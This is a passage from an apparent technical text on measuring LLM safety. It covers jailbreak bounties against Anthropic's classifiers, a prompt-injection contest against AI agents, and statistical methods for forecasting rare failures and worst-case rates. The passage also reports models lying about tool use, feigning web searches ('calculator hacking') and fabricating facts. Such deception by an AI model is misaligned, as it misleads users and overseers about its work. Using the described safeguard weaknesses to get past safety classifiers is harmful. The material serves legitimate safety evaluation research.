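In He and colleagues' study, attacks with a larger query budget did not always succeed more often. Four of the six adaptive attacks had a stated limit, which ranged from 80 to 260 queries per case. Against the undefended Qwen3-4B, the attack allowed 260 queries succeeded in 35% of cases, while the one allowed 200 succeeded in 57.5%. The other two, allowed 80 queries each, succeeded in 17.5% and 25%.

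Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and got past the layered stack's guard model 3% of the time, which made that model look like the best of the seven safeguards. A different kind of attack evaluated only 24 and got past it 19% of the time, although it did much worse against the other six. A developer who had tested only the main attack would have underestimated the guard model's failure rate by more than any other safeguard's.

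A useful report of an adaptive test states the number of attempts, what the attacker could see, which methods the attacker tried, and whether the attacker had practised on the same defence. Practice can take far more attempts than the attack itself. Shah and colleagues' prompt-injection attacker made eight attempts per task in the final test, after training on about 19,200 attempts against each defended model.

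### A bounty and a public demonstration

Automated attackers search in the ways their designers thought of, so some developers also pay people to look for failures. Anthropic did this for its Constitutional Classifiers, language models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes three tests.

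| Test | Attackers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | None (a generated list of prompts) | 10,000 prompts | 4.4% of prompts succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |
| Private bounty | 183 active participants | Over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration | 339 participants | About 3,700 hours and over 300,000 chats in a week | Four participants got all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

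To win up to $15,000 in the bounty, participants had to find a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), estimates the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. One report seemed to succeed at first because some text got through after a classifier had flagged it. The cause was a software error that testing the classifiers alone could not have found.

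The bounty prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, whereas the version in the automated test raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The bounty result and the 0.38-point figure come from different versions, so they can't be presented as the performance of one system.

The demonstration asked about chemical weapons only. The system held out for five days, and all four successes came on the last two. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have reported no successes at all. The company had also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so the later successes may reflect stronger incentives as well as accumulated effort. (A later summary by Anthropic credits the universal jailbreak to a "bug bounty program", but the original account places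 it in the public demonstration.)

The 4.4% is an average over a list of prompts, and it would change with the list. The contests measured whether a group of motivated people could find a jailbreak that works on every question, and roughly how much effort it takes. The single universal jailbreak amounts to one per 339 participants, one per 3,700 hours or one per 300,000 chats. None of these can be used as a failure rate for ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how many ordinary users resemble the participants, or how hard they try.

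Anthropic points out that its demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. But real attackers don't have to stop after a week.

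### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how each of four versions of Anthropic's classifiers fared when paid testers attacked it. The paper counts a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
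|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or about 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate of the four. But if the new version were as weak as the previous generation, that many attempts would still produce one or none about 12% of the time, with an average of about 3.7. The evidence that it is more robust is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, while the reduction in computation is much clearer.

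The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of live traffic. It counts all refusals by the classifiers, including correct ones, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower. Most of the improvement on the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper had already happened by the previous generation in this table.

Getting past a safeguard may also make the model worse at its task, which would make the vulnerability less useful to an attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had beaten the earlier classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. They warn that future attacks may reduce the model's abilities less.

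The production system combines a separate classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. On a fixed set of about 7,000 earlier attempts, this pair did better than either part alone, and the two parts' scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. That is more encouraging about layering than Alotaibi and Ahmed's results. However, the researchers chose the weighting that worked best on the same data, so the optimizer's curse may have inflated the pair's measured performance, and nobody had designed those attempts to beat the combination. The later contest was a better test. This order of work is sensible because fixed attacks make it practical to compare many designs before people attack the one the developer intends to use.

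### A contest with many successes

Contests against weaker defences have had very different results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition, hosted by the security startup Gray Swan, to make AI agents break their deployment rules. Participants submitted 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

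That is about 3.3% of attempts, or a safety rate of 96.7%. But nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries. As in the earlier calculations for repeated attempts, the rate per attempt is a poor predictor of what a persistent attacker will achieve.

### What a failed attack proves

If n independent attempts all fail, the highest plausible success rate is about 3/n. This is because an attack with success rate r fails n times in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals 5% when r is roughly 3/n. The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test, and a determined attacker may try something else.

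The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system were not independent, because people reword failed attempts and abandon approaches that don't work, so this calculation shouldn't be applied to them. Participants are a better unit if they work separately. None of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak, so up to about 1.6% of similar people, or 16 in 1,000, might find one with similar effort.

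The bounty's result of no universal jailbreaks is also compatible with the demonstration's result of one. At the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of work would still produce none about 28% of the time. We therefore can't conclude that the prototype was harder to break than the demonstration version, even before allowing for their different questions and rules.

A contest's result can be accurate for its participants without holding for other attackers. Nobody in the bounty for Anthropic's two-stage version found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

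Alotaibi and Ahmed report a similar result on Llama-2, a second model they tested, where none of their 300 attacks on the full seven-layer stack succeeded. They say they found no successful attack within the stated budget, and explicitly decline to call this a measured rate of zero. The same stack also refused all 500 harmless requests they tried, so its perfect record against attacks means little.

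### Do determined attackers overstate everyday risk?

Most users never spend 20 hours trying to break a model, so a developer might reasonably care more about ordinary traffic. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't harden their models against attack, because attacks are rare and hardening usually makes a model less accurate for ordinary users.

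They support this with a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. If every attack beats the ordinary model, the hardened model makes only its usual share of mistakes on attacks, and all mistakes cost the same, hardening breaks even when

z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, hardening it is worthwhile only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%, even before counting the extra cost of training.

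Hardening is easier to justify if attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack. If a successful attack and an ordinary mistake are equally harmful, hardening is worth a loss of less than 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If the attack does 1,000 times as much harm, hardening is worth a loss of up to about 8.6 points, by Raff and colleagues' equation. They accept that such differences can make hardening worthwhile, and give fraudulent loans as an example. The case is stronger when a successful attack would help someone build a weapon.

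Their model also treats attacks as separate events with a fixed success rate, but one person's universal jailbreak can work for everyone who copies it, and people share jailbreaks readily, as the previous section showed. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks partly because a single reliable method could take someone without expertise through all the steps of a complex process. The universal jailbreak found in the demonstration took about 3,700 hours of collective effort. If 1,000 people had then used it, the effort would have averaged about 3.7 hours per user, and none of them would have needed the finder's skill.

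A rough calculation shows how much the choice of jailbreak could matter. Suppose 0.3% of prompts are jailbreak attempts, as in the 2023 chat logs, and 4.4% of these succeed, as in Anthropic's automated test. A million prompts would then contain 3,000 attempts and about 130 successes. If the same people all switched to a jailbreak that always worked, all 3,000 attempts would succeed, about 23 times as many.

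How long the higher rate lasts depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak. If the system handles a million prompts a day, a fix within a day would limit the extra successes to about 2,900, while a fix after a month would allow nearly 90,000. Anthropic's demonstration didn't measure this, because the company deliberately left its classifiers unchanged. A contest that let the developer respond could measure both how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak and how long the jailbreak keeps working.

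## Forecasts checked against larger samples and live traffic

Contests measure how much effort it takes to break a model, but a developer about to release one also wants to know how often it will fail in use. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a forecasting method and checked its forecasts. OpenAI's method estimates how common a failure will be, and Anthropic's estimates how bad the worst inputs will be. Both start from a random sample of inputs, so their forecasts depend on who wrote those inputs.

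### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes OpenAI's method. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cuts each conversation off after that message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) checks them for the known kinds. The share of replies that fail is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks live conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

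This is a representative test set built from past traffic, in which real users wrote every message. It also helps keep models from recognizing that they are being tested, because GPT-5.2 took simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as it did live ones. The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model's answer. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

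The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the results of a web search.

### How the forecasts compared with live traffic

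The simulation was compared with two other forecasting methods. The first was a test that OpenAI already used for launch decisions. It consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved and covers nine of the harmful-content categories. The second method assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

Both tests could predict whether a rate would rise or fall in 27 cases, one for each of nine categories at each of three launches. In 13 of these cases, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the test built from past failures did so in 7 (54%). Three of that test's six misses were on extremism. No model failed any of its extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the live rate changed at every launch.

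Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nobody knows before a launch which rates will move that much. Across all 27 cases, the score was 20 (74%) to 16 (59%).

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence, because the team finalized them before looking at the live results. It registered a first set before the release and revised them afterwards, once it had made the simulation more realistic. The table shows some of the accurate and inaccurate forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

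| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the launches. A true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or about 7.

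Many rates hardly changed from one model to the next, so assuming no change also worked well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The result for those 11 categories overstates the simulation's advantage, because the no-change assumption necessarily does badly where rates changed a lot.

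### Where the errors came from

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The live rate was 21 times the forecast. Calculator hacking is also the only new behaviour the method found. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers ran the audit retrospectively, they found that it would have caught the behaviour before that launch.

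To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own live conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining gap had to come from the simulation itself, such as tools that behaved differently. They also compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations to see how much the older mix of inputs mattered. Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

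In the earlier identity, flaws in the simulation make r differ from r′, and an outdated mix produces the covariance. This experiment therefore comes close to measuring the covariance for a live system, and the covariance was modest for an ordinary product launch. But the live sample covers only days 7 to 21 after the release, and jailbreaks in 2023 took an average of 23 days to spread from forums to websites. If someone found a weakness in GPT-5.4 in its first week, few others may have known about it by the time the measurement ended.

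Rates also changed while a model was in use. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues had drawn their sample from a long period, but they suggest using the most recent traffic instead.

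An older mix of conversations seems to make forecasts worse. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough to be useful to outside auditors, who have no access to a company's logs.

### Whose inputs the simulation covers

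The main study used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the API (through which other software calls the model), the coding tool Codex, OpenAI employees, and any conversation with an attached file. Someone planning to misuse a model might well prefer a temporary chat for privacy or the API for automation. Williams and colleagues say readers should treat the forecasts as "estimates conditional on the sampled traffic distribution."

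OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a companion post about WildChat, OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure only if the true rate is about 0.003% or higher.

The biggest limitation for steering is that any users in the sample who were looking for weak spots were looking for those of the old model, as is also true when fraud detectors are tested on later traffic. Suppose the new model fails on 20% of a type of input that made up only 0.01% of old traffic because users had no reason to send it. The simulation would correctly forecast that this type causes about 2 failures per 100,000 total inputs. If steering users then discover the weakness and send enough of these inputs to make up 2% of all traffic, the rate rises to about 400 per 100,000, or 200 times the forecast.

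OpenAI has since used the method for coding agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Replaying such tasks is harder because an agent may call hundreds of tools, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. In the June study, another language model imitated the tools. When that model could see the original session, the code and past tool outputs, a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the inputs in these simulations came from employees doing their jobs, who had little reason to make the model fail.

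### Elicitation probabilities

Anthropic's method is designed for failures too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. This is the same as the failure probability r(x). A tester who asks each query once learns only whether it passed or failed, but two queries that both passed can have elicitation probabilities of one in ten and one in a billion.

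A tester can measure the probability by sending the same query many times. For one particular answer, the tester can also calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The worst of n queries should be somewhere near p(n). A test with 900 queries gives a decent estimate of p(90) and a rough one of p(900), but it contains no direct information about p(90,000). To get there, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

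ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for a wide class of distributions S falls roughly exponentially at the top end. Its logarithm is then close to a straight line, with a negative slope a:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

By definition, one query in n has a score above ψ(n), so S(ψ(n)) = 1/n. Substituting this gives −log n = aψ(n) + b, and therefore:

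ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper's version has the wrong sign in front of b. The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, chooses n, and converts the result back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 900 queries, the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of one in a million for the top 1 in 90 queries and one in 10,000 for the top 1 in 900. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.4. The last two rows of the table show the forecast.

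| Queries | Score of the worst one in that many | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 900 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 9,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 90,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Asking each of the 900 queries once would almost certainly produce no failures, and the tester might report a perfect result. But the worst of 90,000 queries is forecast to produce a failure about once in 60 tries. Someone who found that query and sent it 100 times would have an 81% chance of at least one failure, if the attempts were independent.

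For a deployer worried about users choosing inputs they know will fail, a forecast of the maximum failure rate has an advantage over an average. If users share the 90,000 queries and all switch to the one most likely to cause a failure, the average failure rate rises enormously, but the maximum doesn't change. The forecast therefore estimates the highest failure rate users can achieve per attempt, however they change the mix of queries. This holds only if the queries users try come from the same source as the test queries.

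### Checks on larger samples

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on queries written by a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, not on live traffic. The model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers made forecasts from small random subsets of these queries and compared them with results from larger subsets. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

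When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so the forecasts outside that range must typically have been wrong by a factor of well over 1,000. These ratios are less alarming than they sound because most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

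In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, for samples of up to 10,000 queries.

The paper states that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the simulated attackers don't adapt. It leaves changes in the mix of queries to later research.

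### When a rare kind of input is missing

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method when those assumptions fail. They used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models.

The method needs a straight tail and a test that includes the riskiest kinds of input. In the worked example, suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that succeeds half the time. A test of 900 queries has a 91% chance of containing none of them, so the forecast stays at 1.7%. Among 90,000 queries there would be about nine, and the true worst case would be 50%, about 30 times the forecast. No curve fitted to the ordinary queries could reveal this. The queries in Anthropic's experiment all came from one model with one set of instructions,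 so they were probably more alike than real users' prompts and easier to forecast from.

The forecast was again less accurate when the mix of prompts changed between testing and deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum used a game in which users try to get a model to reveal a password. They drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, and the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

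Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures fall where the line predicts. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password game, and a gentler version cut it about threefold on toxic prompts. But when the mix of inputs changed, they needed samples of the new mix to do this, and a developer won't have those if users have yet to look for weak spots. They also warn that a model trained to lower a risk score can do so without becoming safer.

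Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

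The researchers used this method to measure how much the wording of a request matters. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million. Another model reworded the question 25 times without trying to attack Phi-4, and the most effective version had a 19% chance of getting a harmful answer. A random sample of prompts is unlikely to contain that exact wording, but a user who keeps rephrasing might find it.

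Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case on unseen queries accurately, but they split the reworded questions at random, so nearly every "unseen" question had other versions of itself in the test. Forecasting for such questions is much easier than forecasting for a new kind of request. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which proposes another way to estimate rare answers to a single prompt, describes the field as at an early stage.

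### Why tests of known failures and random samples disagree

The OpenAI results and the research on rare failures are both correct, because they concern different mixes of inputs. OpenAI found that random traffic predicts live rates better than tests built from past failures, which could suggest that developers should drop those tests. The research on rare failures could suggest keeping them, because a random sample contains almost nothing about the inputs that a determined user will look for.

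Suppose an update to the model in the running example lowers its failure rate in the weak slice from 20% to 10% but raises the rate elsewhere from 0.1% to 0.3%. About two thirds of the old version's failures were in the weak slice, so a test built from the old version's failures takes about the same share of its inputs from that slice.

| Inputs | Old version fails | Updated version fails |
|---|---|---|
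| Random sample of ordinary traffic | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| Test built from the old version's failures | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Only weak-slice inputs | 20% | 10% |

The updated model does much better on the test built from failures, but its failure rate in ordinary traffic is a third higher. The update also halves the chance that users who steer toward failures will succeed, and it is the safer version overall once the weak slice exceeds about 2% of traffic. A developer needs both of the first two rows to decide between the versions.

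The table also shows a selection effect. The old version failed on all of these inputs when the developer collected them, but it fails on only 13.4% when rerun on them, assuming that inputs within each slice are equally likely to fail. A developer who compared a new model's result with the original 100% would see a large improvement even if nothing had changed. This is the winner's curse again, with inputs that looked unusually bad instead of models that looked unusually good. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports a related example in which two earlier models did worse on a fixed set of jailbreaks. OpenAI says this was expected because attackers had designed the prompts to break earlier models.

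Converting such results into live rates is difficult. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts in OpenAI's test but in 0.063% of live replies, a more than 300-fold difference. Williams and colleagues tried to convert between the two rates by fitting a curve for each category to results from three earlier models. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the test prompts, and the curve predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 live replies, but the actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

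Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the same distinction between searching for failures, which doesn't show how likely they are, and random sampling, which can estimate probabilities but finds too few rare failures to measure. Their method tries to find rare failures and estimate their probability. It draws random prompts, keeps the riskiest share (say a tenth), generates more prompts like those, and repeats. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent the riskiest one in 1,000 of the original distribution. The researchers used the method to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution that a computer can sample easily, and the researchers say their results don't estimate how often such answers will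 occur in deployment.

### Sampling risky inputs more often

A simpler compromise is stratified sampling. The tester divides real traffic into groups, oversamples the risky ones, and corrects for this by weighting each group by its share of traffic. If group h makes up a share Q_h of traffic and fails at a measured rate r_h, the overall failure rate is the sum of Q_h × r_h over all groups. Williams and colleagues suggest something like this for rare failures in future versions of their simulation.

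Suppose a tester can grade 10,000 inputs. The table compares a simple random sample with one that takes half its inputs from the weak slice. Margins of error are at the 95% level, in percentage points.

| | Random sample | Half from the weak slice |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-slice inputs graded | About 100 | 5,000 |
| Margin for today's mix (failure rate 0.30%) | ±0.11 | ±0.09 |
| Margin if the weak slice grows to 30% (failure rate 6.07%) | ±2.4 | ±0.3 |

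Stratifying barely helps for today's traffic, but it makes the margin about seven times smaller for the steered traffic, with no extra grading. The tester can also reuse the sample for any other mix of the two groups by changing their shares.

Pinterest does something similar every day to estimate what share of the content its users see breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that an existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and riskier and more widely seen items have a higher chance of selection. Each item then counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

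estimated rate = Σ(C·Y/p) / Σ(C/p)

C is the number of times people saw the item, Y is 1 if the item breaks the rules and 0 if not, and p is the item's chance of selection in each draw. The risk score affects only which items the system checks, so a bad score makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. The estimate stays unbiased only if every item has some chance of selection, so the system adds a small constant to every score.

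Grading errors can easily distort such estimates. If 0.1% of items break the rules and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flagged items break no rules, and the measured rate is almost twice the true one. Dobi and colleagues therefore try to minimise false alarms first, and they measure the grader's errors on a random sample drawn the same way as the main one.

The same approach could extend OpenAI's simulation to rarer failures. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, and a classifier that takes little compute can flag 1% of conversations that contain 90% of these failures. A million random conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average, while a million flagged ones would contain nine. To collect a million flagged conversations, the developer would have to run the classifier on 100 million. The 10% of failures that the classifier misses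 would usually go undetected. If a sample of a million unflagged conversations did include one, it would be weighted so heavily that the estimated failure rate would be about ten times too high.

Stratified sampling only partly corrects for steering because, like multicalibration, it can miss worse subgroups inside a listed group and inputs that nobody has sent yet. A developer can add a group of attacks that paid testers found and measure how often they succeed, but past traffic doesn't show how common they will become. If the attacks succeed 90% of the time, each 0.1% of traffic they make up adds about 0.09 percentage points to the failure rate, and the developer has to guess their future share of traffic.

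## One example run through six evaluation designs

Suppose a developer can grade 10,000 outputs from the model in the running example. The model fails on 20% of inputs in the weak slice and 0.1% of the rest. The weak slice starts at 1% of inputs and grows to 30% after release, so the true failure rate rises from 0.30% to 6.07%. The table shows what the developer would get from each of six designs. Margins of error are at the 95% level, in percentage points.

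| Design | Failure rate reported | Data | What the developer has to know | How steering could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test set | 0.30% ± 0.11 | 10,000 graded test outputs | The future mix of inputs | Send more weak-slice inputs |
| Separate rates by slice | 20% ± 1.1 and 0.1% ± 0.09 | 5,000 graded outputs from each slice | Which slices to list | Find worse inputs inside a slice |
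| Worst-slice bound | At most 6.07% ± 0.3 | The same 10,000 outputs | The slices, and a limit of 30 on the traffic weight | Exceed the limit, or send inputs absent from the test |
| Multicalibrated predictor | 0.30% at first, 6.07% ± 0.4 after steering | The same 10,000 outputs, plus 10,000 ungraded live inputs | Features that identify the weak slice | Find worse inputs that have the same features |
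| Ten adaptive attackers | 11.5% of attempts succeed | 1,000 graded attempts per attacker | How real attackers search | Search longer or differently |
| Random live sample | 6.07% ± 0.5 after steering | 10,000 graded live outputs | How to recognise a failure | Do the damage before anyone grades the sample |

Only the random test set has a headline number that is too low by a factor of 20, but its data still contains evidence of the weak slice. About 20 of its 30 failures come from that slice, which has only 100 of the 10,000 inputs. A developer who read the failures might well notice what most of them had in common.

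Separate rates are more useful than the average because anyone can combine them with a new mix. If the weak slice grew to 10% of traffic, for example, the overall rate would be 2.09%. The predictor does this calculation automatically, and the transfer proof shows that its answer is right for any mix the audited slices can describe. Its estimate here is about as precise as one from grading 10,000 live outputs, and the developer can update it every hour without grading anything new.

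A live sample needs no list of slices, but it measures failures that have already happened. Suppose the system handles a million inputs a day and the developer grades 1,000 of them. If the weak slice jumps to 30% of traffic, the first day's sample will contain about 61 failures instead of the usual 3, an obvious increase. By then users will have caused about 60,700 failures. If steering users send only 2% of traffic, the day's sample will contain about 7 failures, and chance alone would produce at least that many roughly one day in 30. After a week the developer would have about 49 failures instead of the usual 21, which is convincing evidence of an increase.

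The attackers' success rate depends heavily on how many attempts each one makes. Suppose each attacker draws inputs from the test mix until an input from the weak slice causes a failure, recognises what that input has in common with the rest of the slice, and then sends only inputs from the slice. The first such failure takes 500 attempts on average. With 100 attempts each, only 18% of attackers would find the slice, and 2.1% of all attempts would succeed. With 1,000 attempts, 86% would find it and 11.5% of attempts would succeed, and with 10,000 attempts the success rate would be 19%. These figures all describe the same model, and none of them is a forecast of the failure rate in use.

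### Deriving the worst-slice bound

Let k be the largest traffic weight any input can have, meaning that no input is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployment failure rate then cannot exceed the average failure probability over the 1/k of test inputs most likely to fail.

To do the most damage, users would give weight k to the inputs most likely to fail and stop sending the others. The weights must average 1 over the test mix, so at most 1/k of the mix can get weight k.

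The proof takes one line. Let q be the failure probability at the edge of the worst 1/k of test inputs. Since w averages 1 and always lies between 0 and k,

E[w·r] = q + E[w·(r − q)] ≤ q + k·E[max(r − q, 0)]

The right side is the average failure probability over the worst 1/k, because it adds that group's average excess over q to q itself.

With k = 30, the worst 1/30 is 3.33% of the test mix. It contains the whole weak slice, which is 1% of the mix, and another 2.33% from the rest. The average is (1 × 20% + 2.33 × 0.1%) / 3.33, or 6.07%. This equals the true rate after steering because steering raises the weak slice from 1% to 30% of traffic, the largest increase that k = 30 allows.

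| Largest weight k | Worst share of test inputs | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.70% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.09% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 6.07% |
| 100 or more | 1% or less | 20% |

The bound rises as k grows, until it reaches the failure rate of the weak slice. If some inputs within the slice fail more often than others, the bound keeps rising above that rate.

A cruder bound also works without slices. Since w is never more than k, the deployment rate is at most k times the average test rate, or 9.0% here with k = 30. Knowing where the weak slice is lowers that ceiling only to 6.07%. Most of the protection comes from the limit on k, which is an assumption about users that no test of the model can confirm.

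A developer who can't justify a particular k can work backwards from a failure rate they would accept. In the example, the failure rate stays below 1% if k is below about 4.5. The developer could then count how many live inputs fall in each slice, without grading any outputs, and investigate any slice that grows by more than this k.

The bound does not hold for inputs that the test could not have included, because their weight is infinite. The test contains no evidence about these inputs, so the developer has to assume that they all fail. If they make up a share β of traffic, and the limit of 30 holds for the rest, the best available bound is (1 − β) × 6.07% + β. This is 7.0% when β is 1% and 15.5% when β is 10%.

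### Estimating it from test results

In finance the average over the worst cases is a standard measure called conditional value at risk. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, show how to estimate it for a prediction model before release. (They describe subpopulations by their minimum share of the data, α, which corresponds to 1/k here.)

The main difficulty is that each test input yields a pass or a failure, not a failure probability. If the developer took the worst 333 of 10,000 outcomes, they would get all 30 or so failures and about 303 passes. That gives a failure rate of 9.0%, the same as the crude bound, because it assumes every input would certainly give the same result again.

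Li and colleagues instead split the data into two parts and fit a model on one to predict failures from chosen attributes, which for a chatbot might be the language, topic and length of a request. They use the model to rank the inputs in the other part, average its predictions for the worst 1/k, and correct that average by the difference between predicted and actual failures in the same group. They then swap the parts, repeat the process and average the two results. The outcomes used for the correction don't affect the ranking, so the method also avoids the winner's curse that comes from picking the slice with the worst measured rate.

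The method gives confidence intervals and can handle combinations of attributes that nobody thought to list. But it can only find weak slices that differ from other inputs in the attributes it uses. If the weak slice matches the other inputs in language, topic and length, the model will predict 0.30% for every input, and the estimated bound will be about 0.30% however large k is. The estimate also gets less reliable as k grows, because the guaranteed limit on its error is proportional to k.

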